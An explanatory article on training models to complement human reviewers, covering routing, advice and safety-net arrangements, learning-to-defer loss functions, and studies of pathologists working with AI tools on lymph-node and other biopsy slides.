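# Training models to complement a human reviewer rather than to maximize their own accuracy

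## Why the most accurate model may not make the best partner

Human–AI complementarity occurs when a person and a machine-learning model make better decisions together than either would alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define it as the team having a lower error score than both the person and the model on the same set of cases.

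The subject matters wherever a model works alongside a reviewer. A reviewer is anyone who checks cases or makes the final decision, such as a radiologist reading mammograms, a moderator deciding whether a post breaks the rules, or a rater judging whether a chatbot's answer is true. Developers usually build the model without taking the reviewer into account. They collect cases with a known right answer (the ground truth, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict) and train the model to get as many of them right as it can by itself.

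Complementary training optimizes a model for team accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions it and the reviewer make together, rather than for its own accuracy. The model can therefore lose accuracy on cases the reviewer handles well if it gains accuracy in the reviewer's blind spots, the kinds of case on which that reviewer errs much more often than on others. This trade only makes sense if the model cannot master the whole task. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) argue in *Learning to Complement Humans* that when perfect accuracy is out of reach, a model's limited capacity should go to the cases where it brings the most benefit, such as those that people find hard.

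### Routing, advice and the safety net

How much a model helps depends on how its answers reach the final decision.

Under routing, a rule called the router decides case by case whether the reviewer's answer or the model's answer counts. The reviewer may never see the cases that go to the model, which is where the savings in time come from. (Training the model and the router together goes by the name of learning to defer.)

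When a model gives advice, the reviewer sees its answer, often with a confidence score, and may override it. The reviewer therefore acts as the router, deciding in each case whether to trust the model's answer. Advice can also lead to a final answer that differs from both the reviewer's and the model's original answers. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of averaging a person's and a model's estimates of a number. The danger is over-reliance, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong answer on a case they would have got right alone.

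With a safety net, the reviewer judges each case first, without seeing the model's answer. The model raises an alert only if the reviewer has called the case normal and the model's answer differs. The reviewer then looks at the case again.

The safety net treats false positives and false negatives differently. A false positive is a healthy patient called ill, or a harmless post called harmful. A false negative is an ill patient called healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the reviewer or model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Accuracy alone can hide both measures. If 10 of 1,000 people screened have cancer, a model that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

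A safety net can change a final decision only from normal to abnormal. If the reviewer's first look stays as careful as before, sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. Whether the safety net is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the reviewer accepts for each missed case found.

### One thousand cases

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has to judge 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 subtle, and is right on 98% of the routine cases and 60% of the subtle ones. Model A, built to be accurate on its own, is right on 96% of routine cases and 75% of subtle ones. Model B has much lower accuracy on routine cases (80%) in exchange for higher accuracy on subtle ones (90%).

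| Who decides | Routine cases right (of 800) | Subtle cases right (of 200) | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 784 | 120 | 90.4% |
| Model A alone | 768 | 150 | 91.8% |
| Model B alone | 640 | 180 | 82.0% |
| Reviewer on routine, Model A on subtle | 784 | 150 | 93.4% |
| Reviewer on routine, Model B on subtle | 784 | 180 | 96.4% |

If routine cases go to the reviewer and subtle ones to the model, the team with B makes 36 mistakes and the team with A makes 66, even though A scores nearly ten points higher on its own and would be chosen on that basis. B's 160 errors on routine cases don't affect the team's total, because the reviewer handles those cases.

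With a router, the specialised Model B can lead to higher accuracy than Model A, but it does worse if there is no router and the reviewer, tired or simply trusting, accepts every answer the model gives. Accuracy is then the model's own, which is 91.8% for A and 82.0% for B. Compared with working unaided, the reviewer does slightly better with A but makes 84 more errors with B.

Real routers fall somewhere in between. Suppose the router sends the same share of routine and subtle cases to the wrong party. Each percentage point of misrouted cases reduces the number of correct decisions per thousand by about 2 for the team with B and about 0.5 for the team with A. B's advantage is gone once the router misdirects 19% of cases. At about 29%, the team with B does no better than the reviewer alone.

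### What a gain requires

A team can beat both of its members only if each is right on some cases the other gets wrong. A third model that failed on exactly the same 96 cases as the reviewer would leave the team at 90.4% accuracy however the two were combined, because neither could correct the other's errors. The upper limit on a team's accuracy is the oracle ceiling, the accuracy of a perfect router that picks the right answer whenever either member has it. If the reviewer's and model's errors were independent within each kind of case, the oracle ceiling in the example would be 97.9% with Model A and 98.9% with Model B.

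The team also needs a way to decide whose answer to use. In the example, the router could identify the subtle cases. In practice, teams usually rely on confidence, which helps only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives limits on team performance from the correlation between the two sides' errors and from how well each side's confidence tracks its accuracy. Complementarity itself can't guide the choice in a given case because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, measuring it requires the ground truth, and anyone who had the ground truth would not need the model.

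*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an exact condition for a team to outperform both the reviewer and the model on yes-or-no decisions. If the team always accepts an answer that reviewer and model share, its decisions differ from the model's only where the reviewer's answer prevailed over the model's. The team therefore beats the model if the reviewer was right in more than half of those cases. Likewise, it beats the reviewer if the model was right in more than half of the cases where the model's answer prevailed. The team outperforms both if and only if both majorities hold, and neither partner's overall accuracy is part of the condition.

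They then applied the framework to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI answer and made a final decision. (This resembles a safety net, except that the clinicians saw the AI's answer on every case.) Clinician and AI together did better than either alone in only three of the seven. In one of these, endoscopists judging bowel lesions were right 77% of the time, their AI tool 73%, and the two together 80%, so a tool less accurate than its users still improved their decisions.

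In the four failures the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians. Radiologists reading knee scans, for instance, scored 76% unaided, the AI 80% and the team 77%. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model erodes people's habit of correcting it. Their own counts fit that explanation poorly. Across the four failed studies, clinicians held on to a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 169 times. They overrode the AI plenty; they were bad at choosing when. (All four studies used simulated AI, so the balance might look different with a tool that clinicians had worked beside for years.)

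Advice can also mislead a reviewer who already has an opinion, because the model may have based its answer on the same evidence. If a radiologist leans towards "tumour" because of a shadow on the scan, and the model flags the scan because of the same shadow, their agreement feels like confirmation but adds very little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who double-counts shared evidence in this way. When the two sides' information hardly overlaps, advice always helps. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak model makes decisions worse and is best withheld; only a sufficiently capable model makes up for the double-counting. This result is mathematical, not experimental, but it is a reason not to dismiss solo accuracy altogether in a model that gives advice.

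Model B may also lose the reviewer's trust. It is wrong on one routine case in five, and this reviewer, who is nearly always right on those cases, will notice. A reviewer who has seen the model get easy cases wrong all morning may well ignore it on a subtle one. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between alignment, where the model earns trust by agreeing with the person, and complementarity, where it corrects the person's errors. No single model can fully do both across all cases. The problem hardly arises under routing, because the reviewer never sees B's routine answers.

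### Where the idea came from

Engineers had machines hand difficult cases to people long before anyone trained a model to compensate for a person's weaknesses. In pattern recognition, letting a model abstain instead of always answering is called the reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace its study to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. They distinguish two reasons to abstain: a case may be ambiguous, so that the model cannot reliably separate the possible answers, or it may be novel, too unlike anything in the training data.

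Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for trading errors against rejections, in which the model abstains. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right, and suppose a correct answer has no penalty, a mistake has penalty E and a rejection has penalty R. The average penalty for answering is then (1 − p) × E, so the model should abstain when this exceeds R, that is, when p < 1 − R/E. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for a rejection, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

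The rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, regardless of who receives the case. Model A is least reliable on subtle cases, so a reject option would tend to send those to the reviewer, who is even less reliable on them. If A kept all 800 routine cases and passed on all 200 subtle ones, the team would get 888 right, fewer than either the reviewer or the model would alone.

A separate line of research, much of it by Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research, is about when a system should involve a person at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email for signs that the user would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated how likely that was, weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each response, and then filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing.

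Call routing is a harder version of the problem because human operators' time is scarce. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) combined predictions of when an automated call would fail with a model of the queue for an operator. *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) developed the approach on about 60,000 logged sessions from Microsoft's internal directory line, where speech recognition had put 45% of callers through to the right person. At each step of a call, the models predicted how it would end and how long it would take. The policy transferred the caller as soon as the expected time left with the machine exceeded the expected time to wait for an operator and be served. It might therefore transfer a call that was going badly when the queue was short, but leave the same call with the machine when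 the queue was long. In simulations on the logged sessions, the policy shortened calls.

*Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) applies similar reasoning to Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. The paper's system predicts both the eventual consensus on a galaxy and the next volunteer's vote, and requests another vote only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of collecting it. In a replay of votes the project had already collected, the system reached the highest attainable accuracy with 47% of the volunteers' contributions.

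These systems considered the person's abilities, or at least the person's availability, when deciding whom to ask. According to Wilder and colleagues, the predictive models inside them still learned to maximize their own accuracy. In the thousand-case example, this is like building a good router around Model A. If the router can only distinguish routine cases from subtle ones, that combination reaches at most 93.4%. Wilder and colleagues set out to train the model and the router together.

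## Lymph-node slides: a model trained around pathologists' errors

Wilder and colleagues tested their method on two tasks, one of which was detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Surgeons remove the first nodes that the tumour drains into, and a pathologist searches thin stained slices of them for cancer cells to guide further treatment. Pathologists classify what they find by size. A macrometastasis is more than 2 mm across, a micrometastasis is between 0.2 and 2 mm, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. The work is tedious because pathologists spend much of their time searching for small traces of cancer in nodes that have none. About two thirds of these nodes are free of cancer, according to *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024).

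### The team's score and the joint loss

For each case, the training data contain an input x (such as measurements taken from a slide), the ground truth y, and the answer h that a reviewer gave. The model m turns x into a probability for each possible answer. The router q also takes x as input and outputs 1 if the team should ask the reviewer and 0 if not. Each query carries a penalty c. If a correct answer is worth 1, a penalty of 0.1 means that ten queries cancel out one correct answer.

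The team's utility is the average, over all cases, of

q(x) · [u(y, m(x, h)) − c] + (1 − q(x)) · u(y, m(x))

where u is the value of the final answer given the truth, and m(x, h) is the answer the system gives once it has heard from the reviewer. The first half applies when the team asks and the second half when it doesn't. Ordinary training improves only m(x) in the second half, as if q were zero on every case.

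In the procedure that Wilder and colleagues call "fixed", developers first train the model to be as accurate as possible alone, then freeze it and look for the router that gives the highest team utility with that model. Joint training changes the model and the router together. This is difficult because neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces a loss (a measure of how bad the current answers are), and the router's yes-or-no decision, q, cannot change by a small amount. So during training q may take any value between 0 and 1.

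The obvious loss would then be a weighted average, with q times the loss after asking plus 1 − q times the loss without asking. In practice this often made training unstable. Mixing the two answers first, and computing a single loss on the mixture, worked better:

ℓ(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q

Here h puts a probability of 1 on whatever the reviewer said. (The general method lets the system revise the reviewer's answer, but simply adopting it gave better results.)

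A high q weakens the model's training signal on a case. The logarithmic loss, a standard choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Suppose the reviewer was right about a slide and the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.20. With q at 0.9, the mixture gives it 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.92. If the model improved to 0.30, the mixture would rise to 0.93 and the loss would barely fall. With q at 0.1, the same improvement would raise the mixture from 0.28 to 0.37, and the loss would fall about 26 times as much. All cases share the same limited set of parameters, so training fits those parameters mainly to the cases where q is low, rather than to those the reviewer will handle.

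When the reviewer was wrong, the mixture gives the truth a probability of only (1 − q) × m. Under the logarithmic loss, raising m from 0.20 to 0.30 then reduces the loss by the same amount whatever q is. A high q on such a case also raises the loss, which pushes the router back towards the model. The training signal therefore weakens on cases the reviewer got right and stays at full strength on the reviewer's mistakes.

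After training, the decision to consult the reviewer has to be yes or no again. The team consults the reviewer when q is larger than (1 − q) times the model's highest probability. At a q of 0.45, for example, it consults the reviewer when the highest probability is 60% (0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33) and uses the model's answer when it is 95% (0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52). Later work on learning to defer replaced this loss with others that have proven guarantees.

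### Asking only when the answer is worth its cost

The second version of the method estimates how much a reviewer's answer would help before asking for it. It needs three models. One estimates the correct answer from the slide, another predicts the reviewer's answer, and the third estimates the correct answer from both the slide and the reviewer's answer.

Suppose the first model gives a slide a 30% chance of containing cancer. Calling it normal would be right 70% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.70. The second model gives a 25% chance that the pathologist will say "cancer" and a 75% chance of "normal", and the third gives either answer a 90% chance of being right. Asking the pathologist therefore has an expected utility of 0.90 minus the cost c, and is worthwhile if c is below 0.20. On a slide with a 2% chance of cancer, calling it normal already has an expected utility of 0.98.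 The pathologist's answer could add at most 0.02, so asking is not worthwhile at a cost of 0.1.

These sums make sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Each network therefore has a small correction layer on top that adjusts its probabilities to match observed frequencies. The fixed procedure trains the three models separately, each for its own job. Joint training runs the whole calculation for every training case:

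1. Compute the expected utility of answering without the reviewer. Picking the single best answer would make the calculation jump, so use an average over the possible answers that leans towards the best one.
2. Do the same for each reply the reviewer might give, and average the results according to how likely each reply is.
3. Convert the two utilities into a q between 0 and 1, which is higher the better asking looks.
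4. Mix the prediction that uses the reviewer's logged answer with the prediction that doesn't, in proportions q and 1 − q, and compute the loss on the mixture plus c·q.
5. Adjust all three networks to reduce that loss. At regular intervals, refit the correction layers.

The structure preserves the team's reasoning about probabilities, and the final loss shifts the networks' training towards the cases the machine will have to answer alone.

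### Galaxies and slides

The larger dataset came from Galaxy Zoo, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The task was to sort each galaxy into one of five classes. The reviewer's answer was a single volunteer's label, and the ground truth was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers.

The slides came from CAMELYON16, an international competition held in 2015 and 2016 to find the best algorithm for detecting metastases in lymph nodes. Wilder and colleagues used 127 slides that a panel of pathologists had judged under realistic time pressure, and drew an answer from the panel for each slide. An expert with unlimited time had supplied the ground truth. They used another 270 slides, which had no panel answers, for pre-training.

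The pipeline followed the highest-scoring competition entries. An image network scored small patches of each slide for cancer and produced a heatmap. The inputs x were measurements of that heatmap, such as the size of the largest suspicious region. Joint training therefore adjusted only the small networks that took these measurements as input and left the image network unchanged.

The table shows how much total loss (classification error plus the cost of queries) falls when joint training replaces the fixed procedure. The results are for the value-of-information version, across query costs from 0 to 0.2. A negative number means that joint training did worse at some query cost.

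| Task | Network | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 layers, 50 units | 2.13% | 9.02% | 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 layers, 100 units | −1.05% | 8.89% | 13.5% |
| Slides | 1 layer | −3.10% | 4.51% | 10.4% |
| Slides, missed cancers count double | 1 layer | −1.26% | 5.13% | 15.2% |
| Slides | 2 layers, 20 units | 0.30% | 1.82% | 2.65% |
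| Slides, missed cancers count double | 2 layers, 20 units | −0.80% | 1.91% | 4.85% |
| Slides | 2 layers, 50 units | 0.00% | 0.03% | 2.31% |
| Slides, missed cancers count double | 2 layers, 50 units | −0.67% | 1.70% | 2.28% |

The gains shrink as the networks grow. A one-layer network can draw only simple boundaries between classes, so it is bound to make many errors, and it matters a great deal which cases it gets wrong. A larger network can fit both the reviewer's hard cases and the easy ones, so it has less need to sacrifice accuracy on one for the other. With unlimited data, developers could keep enlarging the model until this trade-off disappeared, but a large model trained on 127 slides would memorise them. Wilder and colleagues argue that small models are worth improving for that reason.

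Weighting missed cancers twice as heavily as false alarms raised the average gain in all three slide networks, though only slightly in two of them. The most accurate model doesn't necessarily make the least harmful errors. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the team should call a slide cancerous once the probability passes one third instead of one half. When a model can't get everything right, training must then determine which kind of error it makes as well as where it makes them, and knowing which errors the reviewer will catch becomes more useful.

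Many of the differences between joint and fixed training in the table for the slides were not statistically significant, whereas all of those on Galaxy Zoo were. In two of the slide comparisons, with doubled costs and with the smaller network, even the largest gaps reached only p < 0.15.

### Where the errors moved

To see how joint training had changed the slide model, Wilder and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the pathologists' mistakes. Using just two of the heatmap measurements, the tree isolated a region with 10% of the slides and over 68% of the pathologists' errors. In that region, the fixed model had an error rate of 0.29, while the jointly trained model made no errors. In exchange, the joint model did worse than the fixed one in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Total loss fell by about 2%.

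The same pattern appeared with the galaxies. The joint system referred images to volunteers less often for the most common class, which made up over 70% of the images and was easy for the machine, and more often for classes that were hard for the machine. On one of the rarer classes, the joint model made more errors than the fixed model when each worked alone, but fewer when each worked with a volunteer. Model B had the same tradeoff in the thousand-case example, but here it came from training on data.

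The slide result rests on roughly four errors, since ten per cent of 127 slides is about 13 and the error rate among them was 0.29. The tree found this region by searching for clusters in the same errors it then described, so the concentration would probably be lower on new slides. The 2% is also close to the best case. It came from the two-layer network with 50 units, whose average gain across query costs was 0.03%. The experiment is good evidence that joint training moves a model's errors to where the reviewer is strong, but weak evidence that this would make a noticeable difference in a pathology department.

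The blind spot may have come partly from time pressure. The review *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports the competition's results as area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader or algorithm rates a random slide with cancer as more suspicious than a random slide without. Pathologists scored 0.810 with a time limit and 0.966 without one, and the best algorithm scored 0.994. *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues, 2018) reports that sensitivity for micrometastases was 38% with the time limit and 89% without it. A model trained around the time-limited panel's errors has learned to compensate for a weakness that a pathologist with a lighter workload may barely have.

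No pathologist worked with the model. The experiment replayed pathologists' logged answers, which assumes they would have answered the same way if they had known a router was choosing their slides. It also did not test the arrangement most pathology tools use, in which the model advises the pathologist.

### Working with outlines on the slide

The studies of pathologists at work described below measure how people behave once a model takes part, which had to be assumed in Wilder's replay. None of them compares a model trained for team accuracy with one trained for its own accuracy.

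Steiner and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company Alphabet, tested a model called LYNA (Lymph Node Assistant) with six pathologists. Each pathologist read the same 70 slides twice, once with LYNA's outlines around suspicious tissue and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order. They found 91% of micrometastases with the outlines and 83% without, and took 61 seconds per slide with micrometastases instead of 117. On slides without cancer, they saved 26 seconds. Accuracy on macrometastases and on cancer-free slides did not change significantly.

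LYNA was trained on tumour labels alone, without information about pathologists' mistakes, but its errors still differed from theirs. It outlined something on 8 of the 24 cancer-free slides, including a patch of dead fat that it marked with high confidence. The assisted pathologists dismissed all of these false alarms. All six had higher sensitivity and specificity with LYNA than LYNA had alone. So a model can complement a person without being trained to do so, if it misses few tumours and the person is good at rejecting its false alarms.

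When using LYNA, all six pathologists called one slide with a macrometastasis negative, even though LYNA had outlined the tumour in the colour for moderate confidence. Without LYNA, four of the six had missed it. A difference of two readings is too small to support a firm explanation, but the moderate-confidence outline may have reassured pathologists who would otherwise have kept looking. The study could not test the more worrying kind of over-reliance, in which a pathologist skims a slide because the model has marked nothing, since LYNA outlined at least one region on every slide with a metastasis.

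Van Dooijeweert and colleagues found similar results in a small, non-randomised trial in routine care at the University Medical Center Utrecht. Pathologists read 100 node specimens with a commercial detection tool and 90 without it. They found 8 of 10 micrometastases with the tool and 7 of 14 without it. The researchers could count the misses because the laboratory ran a second, more sensitive stain whenever pathologists saw nothing. Among the readings the researchers timed, those with the tool took 3 minutes 41 seconds on average and those without it took 6 minutes 4 seconds.

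Across both arms, the tool itself detected 23 of the 24 micrometastases. In one case, it outlined the cancer cells but the pathologist passed over them. Pathologists had about ten outlines per slide to check, though, most of them of low suspicion. A model on its own can reach such sensitivity by marking a lot of healthy tissue, which someone then has to check and rule out.

The newest study of this kind, *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, September 2026), had four pathologists read 105 slides from breast, colon, lung and skin cancers without and then with LYDIA. With the tool, sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, specificity rose from 89.2% to 92.5%, and the average time per slide fell from 90 to 61 seconds. The biggest gain was for isolated tumour cells, where the pathologists found 40% without the tool and 70% with it. The company that sells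 LYDIA ran the study, and some of the improvement could be practice because the unaided reading always came first.

### When the advice is wrong

Averages like these combine cases where the model helped and cases where it did harm. Kiani and colleagues separated the two in an experiment described in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. Eleven pathologists distinguished two kinds of liver cancer with a model's help. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3, and wrong advice cut them to about a quarter. Overall accuracy went from 89.8% to 91.4%, but the difference was not significant.

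Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, traced the harmful cases to individual slides. Eight pathologists read 115 larynx biopsies with and without a model, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The model sorted tissue into four grades, from normal to invasive cancer, and showed its confidence next to each answer. The pathologists' accuracy on invasive cancer was 90.2% without the model and 92.7% with it, while the model alone reached 89.6%.

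With the model's help, the pathologists missed invasive cancer in 35 of 312 readings. The model was also wrong in 19 of these, all involving the same six slides, which had damaged or awkwardly cut tissue or an unusual form of the disease. In five readings, the pathologist had made the correct diagnosis unaided but changed it to a wrong one after seeing the model's answer. The model had labelled its confidence as low on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists followed it anyway, sometimes diagnosing a harmless condition. Head and neck specialists who made errors chose diagnoses close to cancer.

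A router that withheld the system's low-confidence answers and left the pathologist to judge alone would probably have preserved those five diagnoses. Yet under-reliance was more common here than over-reliance. In 15 other readings, the model correctly identified cancer, mostly with high confidence, and the pathologist chose a milder grade. This matches Campagner and colleagues' counts across their failed clinical studies, where people rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

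In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested whether time pressure makes pathologists more likely to follow a model's advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The study used a real model, trained on one dataset and applied to others as well, so it was accurate on about half the images and made large errors on many of the rest.

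Estimates improved on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the decision to sequence depends on which side of that threshold an estimate falls, and the model made those decisions slightly worse. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert moved across the threshold to the model's side, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times.

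Those 38 reversals give the study's headline figure, an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate understates how often wrong advice misleads people, because its denominator includes all the estimates on which the model was right. But some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the model. Estimating tumour cells by eye is known to be inconsistent, and no group repeated the task without help to show how often experts' estimates change from right to wrong anyway.

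Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but there were too few reversals for Rosbach and colleagues to test this difference. Across all the images, they measured reliance as how far people moved towards the model's number, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant change.

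*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) further analysed the same experiment to estimate how much the expert's first judgement and the model's estimate each contributed to the final answer. The model's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's first judgement, and more under time pressure. Experts relied on it less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

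Time pressure complicates complementary training. A busy pathologist gains most from a model that catches what they miss when rushing, but is also most likely to follow the model when it is wrong.

### A second look in three hospitals

Showing the model's answer only after the reviewer has decided avoids some of this. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in the English health service in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. Their study, Articulate Pro, introduced a commercial tool in stages at three hospitals and covered 1,613 cases. Some of its authors work for Paige, which makes the tool.

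In the stage that resembles a safety net, pathologists wrote and locked their report, then looked at the tool's output before signing off the case. If the report and the output differed by more than a set amount, the case went to adjudication, with a second opinion. Unlike in a strict safety net, the tool's output could also support a milder diagnosis. The tool checked cancer grade too, on a scale from 1 to 5 that influences whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

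Of 386 patients, 21 (5.4%) ended up with a different report, and for five (1.3%) the change could have affected their care. One man whose biopsy would have been reported as benign turned out to have a low-grade cancer, and his doctors put him under surveillance. Nineteen of the 21 changes concerned the grade. In ten of those, the final grade was neither the pathologist's original one nor the tool's. For example, the pathologist graded one cancer 2, the tool graded it 5, and the final grade was 3. In cases like that, the tool helped by prompting another look, even though its own grade was wrong.

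This leaves open how much the model contributed. The protocol sent 142 of the 386 cases, more than a third, to adjudication. The study didn't compare this with getting second opinions on the same number of randomly chosen cases, which would also have changed some grades. The third hospital gave up on this stage after 11 cases because the data entry and adjudication took too long.

The hospitals later let pathologists consult the tool whenever they liked. Pathologists at all three sites ordered fewer additional stains than before the tool was introduced, and at one site reports were ready about 30 hours sooner on average. A before-and-after comparison over roughly two years cannot rule out other causes. A randomised trial might, and Nanfang Hospital in China has registered one, *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement*, with a planned enrolment of 1,000 and main results due after June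 2027.

The case of the man with the low-grade cancer also shows how having the tool as a backup can change the first reading. His pathologist had seen the tiny suspicious spot, thought it was probably benign, and considered ordering a stain to make sure, but expected the tool to flag the spot if a stain was needed. The tool did flag it, and the stain showed cancer. Browning and colleagues report that knowing a second read would follow had shifted the pathologist's threshold. Such a tool may therefore encourage some of the errors it catches.

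## Learning to defer: the loss functions and what they guarantee

Wilder and colleagues chose their loss partly because it trained more stably than the obvious alternative. They had no proof that minimising it would produce the best team. Much of the research on learning to defer is an attempt to supply such proofs. Researchers study which losses lead to the best pair of model and router, how much data this takes, and when training the two together is worth the effort.

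### From rejecting a case to passing it on

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer as an extension of the reject option, replacing the fixed penalty for each rejection with the reviewer's loss on that case. For example, a model that often fails to recognise melanoma without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising it. The reject option is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

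Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with neural networks in the role of the reviewer. One task was to predict which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. Only the simulated judge received data on whether a defendant had reoffended violently, which gave away the answer for those who had. To make the judge less reliable on younger defendants, they flipped its answers for that group with 30% probability, which made it less accurate overall than the model. Learning to defer sent more older defendants and fewer younger ones to the judge than a reject option did. The best teams outperformed both the judge and a model working alone.

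Here the router adapted to the reviewer, but the classifier (the part of the model that predicts the answer) did not have to. Madras and colleagues suggested blocking the router's training signal from reaching the classifier so that the classifier would still predict well on its own. In the thousand-case example, that again means building a good router around Model A.

### The ideal rule

The system loss is the share of cases that the team gets wrong. In the notation used for the slides, with m(x) now standing for the model's chosen answer, it is the average of

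(1 − q(x)) · 1{m(x) ≠ y} + q(x) · 1{h ≠ y}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The first half counts the model's errors on cases it keeps, and the second half counts the reviewer's errors on cases passed on.

If m and q can be any functions at all, the best decision for each x doesn't depend on the others. Suppose that 70% of chest X-rays with a certain appearance show pneumonia. The model does best to answer "pneumonia" on all of them, and is then right 70% of the time. A radiologist who has also read the patients' notes might be right 80% of the time, so these X-rays should go to the radiologist. In general, the team should defer when

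P(h = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

that is, when the reviewer's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer.

The model's best answer under this rule is the most likely class, as it would be without a reviewer. A model with unlimited capacity and data would give that answer for every x, and lowering its accuracy on some inputs would not help. The reviewer could still help by knowing things that x leaves out, but developers could train the model as if it worked alone and add the router later. Complementary training can improve on this only if the model is too simple, or has too little data, to give the best answer for every x.

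Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, illustrate why it can help to train a classifier with its reviewer in mind. Their example has two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. A line can separate the classes in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where the reviewer is perfect. If the classifier trains on every case without accounting for the reviewer, it draws a compromise line that probably fits neither group. Accounting for the reviewer lets it fit the smaller group and defer on the larger one.

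### An extra class for deferral

Like the router's yes-or-no decision, the number of mistakes doesn't change smoothly during training, so training needs a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. The network produces a score for each possible answer and one for deferral, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The team then takes the option with the largest share. The loss on a case is

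−log p(y) − 1{h = y} · log p(defer)

The first term is the logarithmic loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy. The second term rewards deferral, but only if the reviewer was right.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the real loss, given unlimited data and complete freedom in choosing the functions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is. Let a be the reviewer's chance of being right on cases that look like x. Averaged over those cases, the loss is lowest when

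p(k) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + a) and p(defer) = a / (1 + a)

For the X-rays above, a is 0.8, and the shares are 0.39 for "pneumonia", 0.17 for "no pneumonia" and 0.44 for "defer". Since all three shares have the same denominator, the option most likely to be right always has the largest share.

On cases the reviewer gets right, the two terms conflict, because the true answer and deferral can't both have a share close to 1. Training still pushes the network to learn answers that the reviewer could supply. Mozannar and Sontag therefore multiply the first term by a weight α only on cases where the reviewer was right. Setting α below 1 reduces the influence of those cases on the classifier.

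Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a partly trained network gives "pneumonia" a share of 0.2, "no pneumonia" 0.5 and "defer" 0.3. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes two of the scores up or down in the next training step.

| Reviewer's answer | Push on "pneumonia" | Push on "defer" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +0.80 | −0.30 |
| Right, α = 1 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Right, α = 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.55 |
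| Right, α = 0 | −0.20 | +0.70 |

If the reviewer missed the pneumonia, training pushes the network strongly to recognise it. If the reviewer found it, that push is three quarters as strong when α is 1 and a quarter as strong when α is 0.5, and when α is 0, training pushes the network away from the correct answer and towards deferral.

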